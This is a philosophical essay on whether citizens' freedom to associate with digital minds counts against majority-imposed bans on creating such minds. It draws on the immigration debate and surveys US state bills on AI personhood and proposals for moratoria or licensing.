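# Freedom to associate with digital minds as an objection to collective limits on creating them

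## The right to exclude and the citizens it overrides

Freedom of association is a person's freedom to form relationships with willing others and to refuse relationships with anyone else. It covers marriages, friendships, churches, trade unions, firms and chess clubs. Some philosophers hold that a whole political community has a freedom of the same kind, so that a country may turn away immigrants much as a person may turn down a proposal of marriage. Their critics point out that when a country refuses a foreigner, it also stops any citizen who wanted to marry him, give him a job or rent him a room.

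The same dispute arises over digital minds. A *digital mind* is a computer-based system that matters morally for its own sake, for instance because it is conscious. People disagree about whether any exists today, and some doubt that one ever could. The argument assumes that digital minds are possible, since otherwise a law against creating them would exclude nobody. Suppose most people in a country want no digital minds there, but some of their fellow citizens want to create them and live with them. The dispute is over whether the majority may forbid this.

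An *insider* is an existing member of the community that makes the rule. An *outsider* is a non-member, meaning a foreigner in the immigration debate and a digital mind in this one. *Associative freedom* is a person's freedom of association, and the *collective right to exclude* is the right that some philosophers claim for a community as a whole to decide who may join it. A *creation limit* is a ban, moratorium, cap or licence that restricts the creation of digital minds. A *recognition limit* is a law that denies AI systems legal personhood, marriage, property or office without restricting their creation.

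### The argument for a right to exclude

The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman (2008) makes the best-known argument from freedom of association to closed borders in *Immigration and freedom of association*. He starts from the premise that each person has dominion over his or her self-regarding affairs, meaning matters that are that person's own business. He argues that these include choosing one's associates, which requires being free to refuse them. Wellman then claims that a legitimate state has the same kind of right over its own affairs, and concludes that it may refuse any or all would-be immigrants.

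The argument relies heavily on two comparisons. On this view, a country may reject every foreigner, just as a person may reject every suitor and stay single. A golf club may likewise choose its members, and even when a club excludes women, as Augusta National did, the burden of argument falls on whoever wants to force it to admit them.

Most readers will doubt the step from persons to states, and Wellman defends it by asking what would follow if states had no such right. In his example, nearly all Americans vote to merge with Canada, nearly all Canadians vote to stay independent, and the United States could take Canada over without breaking the peace or violating any individual Canadian's rights. The takeover would still be wrong, and since individual rights can't explain why, Canadians must have a right as a group to decline the association. He makes the same point about forcing Slovenia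 into the European Union.

The annexation case is a problem for anyone who thinks that groups can have no rights at all. But Open Borders' *A Critique of Wellman’s ‘Immigration and Freedom of Association’*, an essay on a website that favours free migration, argues that democratic theory explains the wrong better, since Canadians would lose their representation and come under policies they never chose. The philosopher Vinx (2015) also points out, in *Does Freedom of Association Justify Restrictions on Immigration?*, that a state could have a right to refuse mergers with other states and still lack a right to turn away individual people as it pleases. Canada's grievance in the example is against the United States, so we can infer little from it about whether Canada may turn away a single American who wants to move to Toronto.

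Wellman later reduced the argument to three premises, which Mendoza (2015) sets out in *Enforcement Matters*: legitimate states are entitled to self-determination; freedom of association is an integral part of self-determination; and freedom of association includes the right not to associate. A state is legitimate only if it adequately protects its own people's human rights and respects the rights of everyone else. The right not to associate is presumptive, so it holds unless something weightier defeats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immigration* (2010) gives as examples the claims of a refugee fleeing persecution and a child who needs to rejoin her mother.

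Even with those qualifications the right is strong, because a state can use it without showing that the newcomers would commit crimes, lower wages or dilute a culture. Similarly, a woman who turns down a suitor does not have to prove that he would have made a bad husband. This makes the argument attractive to anyone who wants to limit digital minds, since a majority with such a right could refuse them without first showing that they are dangerous. Wellman does consider the citizens whom the right would override. He replies separately to owners who want to invite foreigners onto their own land, and he requires a state to treat everyone subject to it as an equal citizen.

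### The objection

Most objections to closed borders are made on behalf of foreigners, whereas this objection to limits on creating digital minds appeals to the freedom of existing citizens. The legal scholar Somin (2022), in *Immigration and the Economic Freedom of Natives*, similarly examines how immigration restrictions damage the economic liberty of people already inside the country, an idea he notes is far from new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association*, borders limit the associative rights of people on both sides.

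Put as an argument, the objection runs like this.

1. A person's associative freedom covers saying yes to a willing partner as well as saying no to an unwanted one.
2. When a community excludes an outsider, it stops all its members from forming relationships with that outsider within the community, including the members who would have said yes.
3. Losing a vote does not by itself cancel a member's associative freedom.
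4. The associative freedom of the members who said no entitles each of them to stay out of relationships with the outsider. It does not entitle them to keep other members out.
5. So the associative freedom of the members who said no cannot, taken alone, justify the exclusion. The community needs some further reason.

The freedom in premise 1 is modest. Lawyers and philosophers call it a claim-right against interference, which means that if two people want to associate, others have a duty not to interfere. Nobody has to supply anyone with a spouse or an employer. The conclusion is also modest, since it allows that a further reason may exist and may be a good one.

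Premise 2 does not hold of every group in the same way. If a man proposes and the woman declines, only he fails to get the marriage he wanted. He never had a claim to marry her, and no third party has stepped in. Much the same is true when two spouses disagree about admitting a third partner, since the one who says no is refusing a change to her own marriage. Open Borders drops the marriage comparison altogether on the grounds that forming a marriage or changing its membership requires everyone's consent, and a unanimous decision is not interestingly different from an individual one.

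If sixty members of a hundred-member club vote to reject an applicant and forty vote to admit her, the majority overrules the forty on whom they spend their time with. A club's freedom to refuse is therefore more than the sum of its members' individual freedoms, because the refusal is a loss for forty of them.

In a club, the loss is usually bearable for two reasons. First, the forty chose to join and can leave. In *Immigration and Self-Determination*, the philosopher van der Vossen observes that by staying, members of a voluntary group freely accept even the decisions they opposed. Second, they can meet the applicant elsewhere. *Open Borders* describes Billy, a Boy Scout who wants to go scouting with Ahmed, a gay atheist whom the Scouts will not admit. Billy loses something, but he and Ahmed can still share a flat, work in the same office, join another club or be friends.

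If a country holds the same sixty-to-forty vote, neither reassurance holds. Most of the forty percent never chose to join, and if they leave, they have to enter another state with its own borders. The exclusion also affects more than afternoons at the club. If Billy's country keeps Ahmed out, the two of them cannot share a flat or an office there, or live together as a married couple. In a country of ten million voters, four million people are in Billy's position to some degree, though most of them will never have had a particular outsider in mind.

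A defender of exclusion can reply that some citizens lose whichever way the vote goes. If sixty percent vote to admit and forty percent vote to refuse, the forty percent get a fellow citizen they did not want, and they cannot easily leave either. Wellman makes a version of this argument when he says that citizens remain political associates even if they never meet, because together they set the country's course.

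The two losses differ, however. A citizen who wanted to keep the newcomer out may still decline to marry him, hire him or invite him to dinner. She has to accept one more stranger on the bus and perhaps one more voter. Open Borders separates direct associations, roughly those in which people know each other's names, from indirect ones such as sharing a road or a checkout queue, and argues that indirect effects would have to be very large to justify breaking up direct relationships. It adds that somebody has to demonstrate such effects, since a presumption cannot rest on them. Vinx adds that individual citizens have no right to choose their fellow citizens. Nobody may dissociate from a compatriot because she dislikes him. If that is correct, the citizen who loses the vote on admission loses something she may care about a good deal, but she keeps her freedom of association.

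The marriage comparison can also be used against the state's right to exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on immigration illustrates the right to refuse with a woman whose father picks her husband and leaves her no choice. He clearly wrongs her, but a father who forbids a marriage that both partners want also wrongs his daughter, because he violates the same freedom to choose whom she marries. A state that keeps out a citizen's fiancé seems more like the second father.

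### Whether the right belongs to the community as a whole

Wellman answers that the right to exclude belongs to the community and is not the sum of the sixty individual refusals. Van der Vossen distinguishes two ways of understanding a group's self-determination. On an individualist understanding, the group's freedom is just its members' freedom, which they exercise together. On a collective understanding, the group is itself an agent that acts on its own values. Van der Vossen quotes earlier work in which Wellman explicitly takes the collective side and gives the group as a whole dominion over its affairs. Laegaard (2013), in *Territorial Rights, Political Association and Immigration*, also reads the proposal as a right that the people of the state hold collectively.

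On this view, premise 4 is true but irrelevant. The sixty percent claim to have taken part in a collective decision that binds everyone, including themselves, rather than to be extending their private freedom to refuse to other people's relationships.

Wellman defends the group's priority over the individual with the example of Norway, which seceded from Sweden in 1905 after a vote in which more than 99 percent of Norwegians favoured separation. If each individual's freedom of association trumped the group's, a single Norwegian who wanted to stay associated with the Swedes could have vetoed the secession. Wellman thinks that is absurd, and if an individual has no veto over secession, it is hard to see why she should have one over immigration.

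This is a decisive answer to someone who demands unanimity, but the objection given above doesn't depend on that demand. The objection is that the members who lose still have a freedom that counts, and a freedom can count without being a veto. Secession also differs from an immigration ban, because it changes who governs and need not stop anyone from marrying or hiring across the new border. Open Borders describes two ways Scotland might leave the United Kingdom, one with free movement across the border afterwards and one with a closed border that cuts people off from friends, partners and jobs on the other side. The referendum could be identical in both, but few people would call the two outcomes equally just, and only the closed border resembles an immigration ban.

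Vinx goes further and argues that the collective reading hurts the defender's case more than it helps. A religious congregation's right to turn people away comes from its members' individual freedom, and so does its right to expel existing members. If a state's right to exclude came from the same source, the state could expel citizens whom the majority had tired of, which almost no one accepts. So the state's right must be of another kind, more like its power to make laws, which belongs to the state as a public body and binds citizens who disagree. But then the comparisons with marriage and worship no longer support the defender's case, because they rely on individual freedom. A state might still have a right to exclude, but the defender would need a separate argument for it. Uwe Steinhoff, who defends the right to exclude, thinks, however, that the objection about banishment fails, along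 with the objection that states are not voluntary associations.

A defender might leave marriage out and argue from self-determination alone that new members change a country's future, which a self-governing people is supposed to control. Van der Vossen replies that affecting someone's future does not by itself violate their rights. Whether Harvard hires Jim makes a great difference to his life, but his autonomy gives him no right to the job. Similarly, if Canada became so pleasant that Americans moved there in large numbers, the United States would change, but its self-determination would give it no right to demand that Canada stop.

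Vinx's argument also has a lesson for the other side. Citizens routinely live under laws they voted against, usually without being wronged, so the forty percent cannot complain merely that they lost. They have to argue that other people's votes should count for less on whom they may marry, work with or take in than on tax rates or speed limits.

### The same arguments about creating digital minds

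If we replace foreigners with digital minds, the argument for exclusion becomes an argument for limiting the creation of such minds. A legitimate community has a right to self-determination, which includes freedom of association and therefore the freedom to refuse associates. Creating a digital mind inside the community gives it a new associate. So the community may refuse to have any digital minds created, without having to prove to anyone that they would do harm.

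Extending the right to exclude from admission to creation is new. An immigrant who is refused entry goes on existing somewhere else, whereas a digital mind that the law forbids anyone to make never exists. The nearest thing in the older debate is a limit on births, which critics of the argument did raise. Open Borders remarks that a state's right to choose its associates seems to apply to babies as well as immigrants, which most people will find hard to accept. It suggests that Wellman might answer that reproductive freedom is important enough to defeat the presumption in the state's favor. Steinhoff lists the same worry among the objections he rejects. Anyone who defends a limit on creating digital minds in this way faces a sharper form of the problem. They must either accept that the majority also has a presumptive right to restrict births, or identify something about digital minds that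 makes creating one more like admitting a stranger than like having a child.

The insider's objection carries over with small changes:

1. An insider's associative freedom covers relationships with willing digital minds.
2. A creation limit prevents all insiders from having relationships with the digital minds it keeps from existing, including insiders who would have welcomed them.
3. The associative freedom of insiders who want nothing to do with digital minds entitles them to stay out of such relationships. It does not entitle them to keep other insiders out.
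4. So their associative freedom cannot, taken alone, justify the creation limit.

In one respect, the objection matters more here than it did for immigration. A critic of closed borders can always appeal to the rights of the foreigner, who already exists. It is much less clear that a being who never comes to exist has a complaint against the people who prevented its creation. If anyone has a complaint about a creation limit, it is most likely the human who wanted a digital mind's company.

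It is weaker in another respect, because of the word "willing". A foreign fiancé can agree to the association, but a mind that nobody has created has not agreed to anything. The defender of the objection can read the premise as being about minds that *would* be willing once they existed. But then the insider is claiming a freedom to create the other party as well as a freedom to associate with it, and a freedom to associate may not imply a freedom to create.

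### Four requests

People usually ask for a particular thing rather than for associative freedom in general. Suppose sixty percent of a country has voted for a ban on creating digital minds, and four requests come from the remaining forty percent.

Ruth wants to marry a digital companion. Marriage is an *intimate association*, a close personal relationship that, like family, people value for itself. The argument for exclusion also takes its main comparison from marriage, so the majority would be using a freedom modelled on choosing a spouse to stop Ruth from marrying the companion she chose.

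A freight company wants to employ a digital worker to plan its routes. It has no special feeling for the worker and only wants the work done. A human applicant would be one person, but if the digital worker does well, the company wants copies, perhaps several thousand, each of which would be a digital mind in its own right.

Before Owen's mother died, she agreed to a scan of her brain. He wants to host an emulation of her, a program that reproduces the workings of that brain, on a computer in his house. He is not asking for the emulation to be allowed to marry, hold a paid job or vote. Unlike an ordinary outsider, the emulation would resemble, or would be, someone who was a citizen of the country for seventy years.

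The last request comes from a group of developers who want to create digital people and live among them in a settlement they would build. People have long founded communes and other communities around a shared idea of how to live, and the developers see their settlement as part of that tradition. Their neighbours would be living next to a new population that may soon ask for *political membership*, meaning citizenship or its equivalent, with a share in making the laws.

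## What a limit forbids, who supports it and whom it stops

A recognition limit would stop Ruth when she and her companion apply to the county clerk for a marriage licence, whereas a creation limit would prevent the companion from being made. Nearly all American legislation so far limits recognition, but philosophers and campaigners have mostly proposed limits on creation.

### State laws on AI personhood

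In law, a person is roughly anything that can hold rights or duties, which is why companies and cities count as persons. Parham (2026), in *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*, reports that state lawmakers have introduced 23 bills since 2022 on the rights AI systems could hold, and that four states have banned AI personhood: Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee. The word "banned" fits Idaho and Utah better than North Dakota and Tennessee.

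In 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny AI personhood by law. The first sentence of Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) rules out personhood for environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. The second, which is also the last, preserves it for the companies, cities and other bodies that already had it. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the sponsor added the second sentence and the word "nonhuman" after she seemed to realise that her first draft might deny personhood to human beings, who are animals, and to corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. The statute does not define personhood, so a court would have to work out which rights it covers.

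Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) is more carefully drafted. It forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including land, plants and weather. The same chapter of the Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or those of a person other than an individual. A Utah court therefore can't treat a digital mind as a human being or as something like a company. The prohibition binds courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature itself, though a later legislature could presumably repeal it. It puts no duty on private people, so Ruth may still call her companion her husband. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged the law in January 2025. Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case that May as unfit for a court to decide.

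The other two states only define the word "person". North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, in force since April 2023, excludes artificial intelligence from the definition in the state's code. The original bill would have banned granting AI personhood or any right that goes with it, but the legislature cut that language, and Liebman concludes that the law as passed does not prohibit a grant of personhood. Tennessee also narrowed its bill. The sponsors first wanted to exclude AI from the definitions of "life" and "natural person" too, but in April 2026 the Senate replaced the whole text with a clarification of the word "person" (LegiList, *SB 837*, 2025). The bill became law on April 28 (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025). Under such a definition, a legislature could still let digital minds sign contracts by writing "a person or an AI system" in the relevant statute.

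None of the four texts mentions marriage, but Utah's definition probably covers it, since the right to marry is one of an individual's legal rights. Parham notes that even without these statutes, US law does not currently recognise a marriage between a human and an AI system.

The bills that have not passed are more explicit. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from being the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI system, and would make any attempt at such a union void. It would also bar them from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. Parham described the bill as still pending in August 2026.

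Missouri came closer to passing a marriage clause. Senator Joe Nicola's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, which would have denied AI systems the status of spouse or domestic partner, passed the state Senate on May 6, 2026. Six days later a House committee voted against it, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1012* (2025). Nicola told Parham that he plans to file a very similar bill for the session that begins in January.

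Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 would likewise have barred AI systems from being spouses, property owners or corporate officers (MIX 108, 2026). It had a hearing in February 2026, and its official history lists no vote (Wisconsin Legislature, *Assembly Bill 959*, 2026). In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard filed a bill against AI personhood, citing people trying to marry AI companions as one of his reasons (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). In the newest proposal, reported in September, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

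Federal policy may interfere with these limits. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws at odds with federal aims, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*.

### What a recognition limit leaves people free to do

Suppose that all four requests from the previous section come from Ohio, and that House Bill 469 passes as introduced.

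Ruth and her companion can still live together and hold a wedding. People already do similar things with chatbots. Parham describes companion apps on which users exchange symbolic vows, a website that sells a certificate of commitment for $15, and a Las Vegas officiant who took a call from a Californian woman wanting to marry her chatbot, though that wedding had yet to happen. Thaddeus Claggett, the Ohio bill's sponsor, told the radio station 97X that the bill is meant to protect human legal rights, not to stop people from forming emotional attachments to AI. According to Futurism, he is worried because a spouse can acquire power of attorney or make medical and financial decisions for someone else. Under the bill, if Ruth fell ill, the hospital could not turn to her companion as her husband.

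The freight company can run its digital worker and make as many copies as it wants. But it can't employ the worker as it employs a driver, who owns her wages, because under the bill whatever an AI system earns goes to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. It also can't make the worker a manager. These terms may suit a company that only wants its routes planned, but they would bother an employer who thought the worker deserved to be paid.

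Owen's position is stranger, because he may host the emulation of his mother, but the bill seems to make him her owner. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computation, which seems to cover an emulation of a human brain. An owner is anyone who creates, controls or operates such a system. As her owner, Owen has to supervise her and may have to pay for harm she does. She is not sentient for any purpose of Ohio law, and she can't hold title to the savings she built up in seventy years as a citizen.

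The developers may build their settlement and fill it with digital people. None of those residents could own a home there, sit on the board of the company that runs the place, or marry a neighbour. (Whether it could be acceptable to deny them political membership as well is a question for later.)

In these examples the state mostly leaves the relationship alone but refuses to give it legal effect, which makes the objection harder to use against recognition limits. The associative freedom in the objection's first premise is a claim against interference, and nobody is interfering with Ruth's household. She lacks the legal power to change her own status and her companion's by marrying, and it takes a further argument to show that the state owes her that power. Owen has a better complaint, because he wants his mother in the house as a guest and the law makes him her owner regardless of his wishes.

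### Limits on creation

A creation limit stops all four of them, since it removes the other party. None of the personhood laws and bills above has this effect, and no law so far seems to forbid creating digital minds as such. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, an essay in favour of laws on the subject, goes further and states that governance of digital minds does not yet exist.

The closest American lawmakers have come is another Tennessee bill, Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026). It would have made it a Class A felony, the highest of the state's five felony grades, to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support, act as a companion, act as a sentient human or simulate a human being. An aggrieved individual could have sued for $150,000 without proving a particular loss, and a court could have ordered the company to stop running the system until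 it was retrained. The bill as filed would have taken effect in July 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists the subjects of the AI measures that the governor signed that spring, and companion training is not among them.

Even if it had passed, the bill would have been a poor limit on creating digital minds, because the offence depends on how a system behaves, not whether it has a mind. A developer who trained an unconscious chatbot to comfort lonely people would be a felon, while one who made a conscious route planner would be safe as long as he did not train it to be friendly or to seem human. Ruth would lose her companion and the settlement would lose most of its residents. Owen might escape prosecution, since the offence is training, which the bill defines as using data to teach a system, and copying a brain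 is arguably something else.

States have also regulated companion chatbots without forbidding them. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require monitoring and safety features such as a protocol for users in crisis, according to the ABA Journal. Adults in either state can still keep a companion chatbot, so these laws barely limit Ruth's freedom to associate with one.

The proposals to limit creation itself come from outside legislatures. In a 2021 article, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium on research that could yield sentient AI, meaning AI that has experiences. Liebman explains the dilemma behind it. A programmer might one day create billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes, and if those beings mostly served and suffered, it would be a moral atrocity. But giving them rights while companies or governments controlled them could skew elections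 and use up resources. Not creating such beings avoids the dilemma. Because Metzinger's moratorium applies to research, it would affect people well before anyone asked to marry or hire a digital mind. It could also affect researchers who have no wish to create a mind, since "could yield" covers research that might produce one by accident. How many such researchers it would affect depends on which kinds of AI could be sentient, and experts disagree about that.

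The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, puts both sorts of limit in one sentence of its Pro-Human AI Declaration. Under it, nobody may grant AI systems legal personhood, and AI systems should not be "designed such that they deserve personhood". The first half is a recognition limit, and the second amounts to a creation limit, at least if sentience is enough to deserve personhood. The first half would harm digital minds only if some developer failed to keep to the second, because it would then deny personhood to a being that deserved it.

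The declaration is not binding. The critical post *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* points out that creating digital minds may be hard to avoid, because sentience could emerge unintentionally from current or future designs. The post guesses that the institute wants to prevent companies from shifting blame onto their machines or power from becoming concentrated, and argues that existing liability and antitrust law could deal with both. It sees a stronger argument for a ban in the comparison with human cloning and genome editing, where the beings affected cannot speak for themselves and the results may be irreversible.

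### Prevention without a ban

Limits on creating digital minds can be weaker than a ban. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* concludes that a ban is not required and lists alternatives. Most depend on what the essay calls markers of moral patiency, features that count as evidence that a system matters for its own sake. The essay's candidate markers include embodiment, continual learning and certain kinds of recurrent processing, in which a system's later stages feed back into its earlier ones. A government could tax models according to their markers, or make developers liable for mistreating digital minds and require them to carry insurance. It could require extra tests for any system above a set probability of being a moral patient. It could also require a licence, which developers would get by adopting protections such as welfare interviews and a way for the system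 to leave an interaction.

These schemes would affect the four insiders very differently. The essay suggests weighting the tax by how widely a developer deploys a model, so the freight company, with several thousand copies, would pay a lot and Owen, with one emulation, might pay little. But if officials set licence requirements by the probability that a system is a moral patient, an emulation of a human brain would probably face the strictest ones, and Owen would have to meet them without a legal department. The developers might welcome a licence, since they presumably want their future neighbours to be treated well.

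Under a tax or a licence, an insider can still create a digital mind, which a ban does not allow. How much freedom remains depends on the terms. A licence that costs a few hundred dollars and requires a welfare interview places a condition on creating a mind, but one with requirements that no applicant could ever meet is effectively a ban.

Some of the essay's suggestions prohibit nothing. A company might tell its engineers to choose the design with fewer markers when two are equally good, and a government might subsidise simple tools over AI agents. Under such policies, Ruth could end up without a companion because nobody had made one. She could not complain on the objection's grounds, since a developer who prefers not to create digital minds is using the same freedom she claims.

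The essay also notes that a ban might be local or temporary. A five-year moratorium would make Ruth wait, and how serious a loss that is depends partly on her age. The drafters of a local ban would have to decide whether it covers minds created abroad. If Ohio banned creation but let residents host digital minds from elsewhere, Ruth could unofficially marry a companion created in another country, and the freight company could hire abroad. If Ohio kept those minds out too, it would be refusing entry to someone who already exists, and the case would be much closer to the immigration debate.

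### Who supports the limits, and why

Most sponsors of the personhood bills are Republicans, although Camuel is a Democrat and PRIA's *WI SB932* lists a Democrat among the sponsors of the Wisconsin bill's Senate companion. Their reasons vary. Nicola, a pastor who believes in biblical marriage, asks what would stop people from marrying an animal or a tree if they could marry a machine. Maynard and Camuel want to stop companies or criminals from blaming their AI systems when something goes wrong. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions attempts to run chatbots for public office and machines appointed as chief executives.

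Many of these sponsors believe that AI systems are not sentient. Maynard compares AI to a hammer. Claggett told Parham that a voice is not a soul, and his Ohio bill declares every AI system nonsentient. This makes it awkward to defend the bills with Wellman's argument, in which a community refuses an associate, because under the Ohio bill there is no associate to refuse. A ban on creating sentient AI in the same state would also apply to nothing if the law held every AI system to be nonsentient for all purposes.

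People who favour creation limits tend to hold the opposite belief, that digital minds are possible and could suffer. *Ten arguments* gives three reasons for constraining creation. The process of making digital minds might itself wrong them. Copying them will be cheap but protecting them may not be, so a state could run out of capacity to uphold their rights. And whoever creates a being that matters for its own sake takes on duties towards it, which AI developers, unlike most parents, cannot be expected to fulfil if left to themselves. A community that limited creation for these reasons would be acting for the sake of the minds it decided not to create. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* suggests that people who worry mainly about humans could support prevention too, which would give the policy more supporters than either group could provide alone.

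So neither camp relies much on the freedom to refuse associates, which is the only justification that the insider's objection rules out. Most real supporters of a limit would reply that they had other reasons all along, and anyone making the objection would then have to address those reasons.

Opposition to the bills has come more from business than from people in love with chatbots. Parham reports that the Missouri Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, criticised Nicola's bill as a threat to innovation and an expansion of government. Delaware's secretary of state wants to do the opposite of what the bills propose and establish companies that would be run entirely by AI systems and could own assets and go to court. Right-to-compute laws, which protect people's use of computing, also run counter to the bills. The law professor Shawn Bayern told Parham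 that legislators should consider one right at a time and ask whom it would help and whom it might hurt, since the answers for a bank account will differ from those for a marriage. His advice suits Ruth and the freight company, who want different things from the law.

### Counting the people a limit would stop

The number of people who use companion chatbots may be a poor measure of the harm a creation limit would do, though it is evidently large. Parham cites a Harvard Business Review study of more than 12,600 uses of AI between March 2025 and February 2026, in which companionship and therapy ranked first. He also cites the Institute for Family Studies, which reports that a quarter of young adults believe AI may replace human romance altogether. In a 2026 opinion piece in the Miami Herald, a law professor recalls Jeff Bezos's 2016 claim that more than 250,000 people had proposed marriage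 to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

None of these figures counts people who want to create a digital mind. The first ranks uses without counting how many people have an AI partner. The second records a prediction, which someone who dreads the end of human romance may make as confidently as someone who looks forward to it. Most of the proposals to Alexa were presumably jokes.

People who have become close to a chatbot do not necessarily want what Ruth wants either. The law student Thakker (2025) notes that journalists keep finding users who never intended to develop such deep relationships, and that companies have a commercial interest in deepening them. Some users might prefer a chatbot that has no mind. According to the law professor in the Miami Herald, a manufactured spouse is appealing because it is available whenever you want it and never fights over the remote control. A digital mind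 with wishes of its own might be less compliant. If a user's chatbot has no mind and she likes it for its compliance, she could keep it under a ban on digital minds and would have no reason to object to the ban.

The figures can also leave out people whom a limit would stop. Owen may never have opened a companion app, and the freight company will not show up in a survey of young adults. Some people who would welcome a digital mind have no view yet because they have never met one. Chatbot use is therefore a bad estimate of how many people a creation limit would stop, and it could be too high or too low. The objection would apply even in a country with only one Ruth, but a legislature weighing the drawbacks of a limit will want some idea of the number.

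A defender of the collective right to exclude would make a parallel mistake by treating a poll majority as a decision by the community. Suppose a poll finds that seventy percent of adults favour a ban on sentient AI. The respondents answered a question, probably in under a minute, and nobody told them which systems the ban would cover, how long it would last or what the penalty would be. Some of the seventy percent want to spare machines from suffering, and others want to protect themselves from competition. A fair number might make an exception for Owen's mother if anyone asked. Their attitude may be sincere and stable, but they have not taken part in a decision that binds them along with everyone else.

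Poll results can differ sharply from what a legislature decides, as they did in Utah. While the state's personhood bill was in committee, a witness cited a state survey in which 60 percent of residents supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. Legal personhood is one way of giving a lake rights, and the bill would rule it out for any body of water. According to Liebman, the House passed the bill anyway by 58 votes to 11, and the Senate passed it by 19 to 6 without debate. If polls were collective decisions, Utah would have decided both to support rights for its lake and to rule out one of the main ways of granting them.

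A vote in a legislature is at least a decision, though it isn't always a considered one. In Idaho, a bill's sponsor told a committee about an orangutan that kept its personhood when it moved to Florida and a Texas brothel that had planned to give workers' rights to robots. Liebman calls the examples used to promote the Idaho and Utah laws apocryphal. When asked whether anyone in Idaho was causing such problems, the sponsor said nobody was and called her bill "proactive". The committee sent the bill on, and it passed both chambers easily.

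Anyone defending the claim that sixty percent of a country may bind the other forty needs a decision that the community actually made, through a procedure in which people like Ruth and Owen could argue and vote. Tennessee's personhood law, which passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, is a reasonable candidate, but it defines the word "person" in the state code and leaves open whether anyone may create a digital mind.

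## The claim from property and contract

Owen owns his house and the computer in his study. He wouldn't need his neighbours' permission to let a cousin live in the spare room, and he may think that hosting the emulation of his mother is no different, since she would be his guest and he pays for the electricity. An employer can similarly argue that wages are the company's money, so if a worker is willing to take them, nobody else has the right to forbid the deal.

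This version of the objection depends on how much control ownership gives Owen, and on whether the community has any authority to override that control. The importance of the relationship is irrelevant, so he could make the same objection on behalf of a lodger he barely knew.

### Carens on the farmer and his workers

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is probably the best-known modern defence of strong property rights. Nozick never says directly whether a state may restrict immigration, but Carens (1987), in *Aliens and Citizens*, works out an answer from his premises. In Nozick's theory, people have rights before any state exists, including the right to acquire and exchange property. The only legitimate state is a minimal one, which does nothing but protect those rights within a territory. Because it has a near-monopoly on enforcing them, it owes citizens and non-citizens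 the same protection.

Carens imagines an American farmer who wants to hire workers from Mexico. A government that stopped the workers at the border would violate both their right and the farmer's right to make a voluntary exchange. American farm workers might be worse off, but Nozick denies that anyone has a right to protection from competitors. Even Mexicans without a job offer could come in, as long as they didn't steal, trespass or otherwise violate anyone's rights.

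Owners keep the power to exclude. A second farmer may refuse to hire foreigners or rent them a cottage, just as he may refuse a compatriot, but he can't stop his neighbour from hiring them or renting to them. Nozick also allows people to pool their land, govern it by majority vote and keep outsiders off it, provided members are free to leave. Opponents of digital minds could therefore buy a valley and ban emulations there, while the developers bought the next valley and filled it with digital people. Neither group could make rules for the other or for Owen.

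Carens does not base his own case for open borders on Nozick, and the argument depends on the theory of the minimal state, which most people reject. Anyone who thinks that Owen's neighbours may tax him to pay for a school believes that a state may do more than enforce individual rights. The argument works for the farmer partly because the Mexican workers have rights of their own and agree to come, so if Owen relies on it, he has to accept that the emulation has the same rights, including rights against him.

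### How much freedom a restriction costs insiders

Somin relies on much less of Nozick's theory. He assumes only that economic liberty, the freedom to exchange goods and services by consent, has some value. He also distinguishes losing an opportunity from losing a liberty. If Jane turns down a job as his research assistant because someone else pays better, he loses an opportunity but no freedom. If the government keeps Jane out of the country, it restricts his freedom as well as hers, even if she is the only one it would punish. Similarly, segregation laws that restricted where black Americans could go also restricted white Americans who wanted to do business with them.

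Somin then estimates the size of the loss. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States usually admitted about a million legal immigrants a year. If it had admitted ten percent more, and each of the extra 100,000 people had made five transactions a year with natives, there would have been 500,000 more transactions in the first year and 5 million more over ten years. Somin says the total quickly reaches hundreds of millions once we include the people kept out in later years, though on his figures it would take about twenty years to reach the first hundred million. But five transactions a year is a very cautious assumption, since most people buy groceries more often than that. He also cites economists' estimates that abolishing all migration restrictions would eventually double world output.

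These figures are not evidence about digital minds, and the method behind them is hard to apply to such minds. The freight company wants several thousand copies of one worker. If each copy counts as a separate party, the company can increase the number of transactions a ban prevents by planning more copies, but its loss of freedom is unlikely to grow at the same rate. Somin accepts that on some views of liberty certain exchanges matter more than others, and that people can sometimes find a substitute for a lost one. The company could use an unconscious program to plan its routes, but Owen has no substitute for his mother, even though his request would add almost nothing to a count of transactions.

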